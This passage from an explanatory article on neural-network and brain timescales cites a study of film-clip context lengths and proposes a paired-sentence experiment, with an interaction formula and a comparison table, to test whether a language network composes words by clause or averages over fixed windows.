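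*How does longer temporal context enhance multimodal narrative video processing* (Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) varied the context more systematically. It gave models film clips of 3 to 24 seconds and tested how well each clip length predicted brain activity in four people watching films. Clips of about 3 to 6 seconds best matched visual and early language regions, and longer clips best matched higher regions. That order fits the scrambled-story experiments. However, the best clip length depends on what the model can extract from a clip as well as on the brain. Two models that processed only the pictures gained little from longer clips, even though they were compared with the same viewers' brain activity.

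### An experiment that would separate the accounts

A direct test would compare the same words at the same distance, once inside a phrase or clause and once not. These two sentences make this possible:

- The woman said that the man smiled today.
- The woman who saw the man smiled today.

Both sentences have eight words and share six of them in the same positions. In the "said" sentence, "the man smiled" is a clause. In the "who" sentence, the same three words aren't a unit, because the woman smiled, not the man. The experimenter swaps "man" for "boy" and measures the response at "today", two words later in both. If the network uses a fixed window, the swap should have the same effect in both sentences. If it groups words by clause, the effect should be larger in the "said" sentence.

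To find out whether the network also combines the words, the experimenter changes two of them, separately and together:

interaction = r(man, smiled) − r(boy, smiled) − r(man, slept) + r(boy, slept)

Here r is a unit's response at "today" with the given noun and verb. Suppose the unit adds 3 for "man", 5 for "boy", 2 for "smiled" and 6 for "slept". Its responses are 5 for "man smiled", 7 for "boy smiled", 9 for "man slept" and 11 for "boy slept", so the interaction is 5 − 7 − 9 + 11 = 0. The interaction is zero for any weighted sum, whether or not the sum restarts at boundaries. It is 1 for a unit that responds 1 when a man smiled and 0 otherwise.

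The same calculation with "woman" and "girl" gives a useful comparison, because the woman is the one who smiles in the "who" sentence, although "man" is much closer to the verb:

| What the network does | Effect of swapping "man" | Interaction of "man" and "smiled" | Interaction of "woman" and "smiled" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Averages a fixed number of words | Same in both | None | None |
| Averages the words of the current clause | Larger in "said" | None | None |
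| Composes | Larger in "said" | Larger in "said" | Larger in "who" |

A real network isn't a weighted sum, so almost any two words will interact a little. The evidence would be a difference in interaction between the two sentences, averaged over many nouns, verbs and opening words. The opening words need to vary because "said that" and "who saw" could affect the responses for reasons unrelated to the clause. The substitutes should also differ from the original words by the same amount in both sentences, as in Skrill and Norman-Haignere's boundary test.

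Repeating the measurement with units of different lengths would show whether the interactions follow the layer gradient. If the network builds larger units out of smaller ones, "red" and "apples" should interact in an earlier layer than a subject and its verb, two clauses joined by "because" should interact later still, and the windows should lengthen at the same layers. If the windows lengthen but the interactions appear at the same layer for units of every size, or don't depend on the phrase, the longer windows must have another explanation. Repeating the tests on an untrained copy of the network would show how much of either pattern comes from the architecture.
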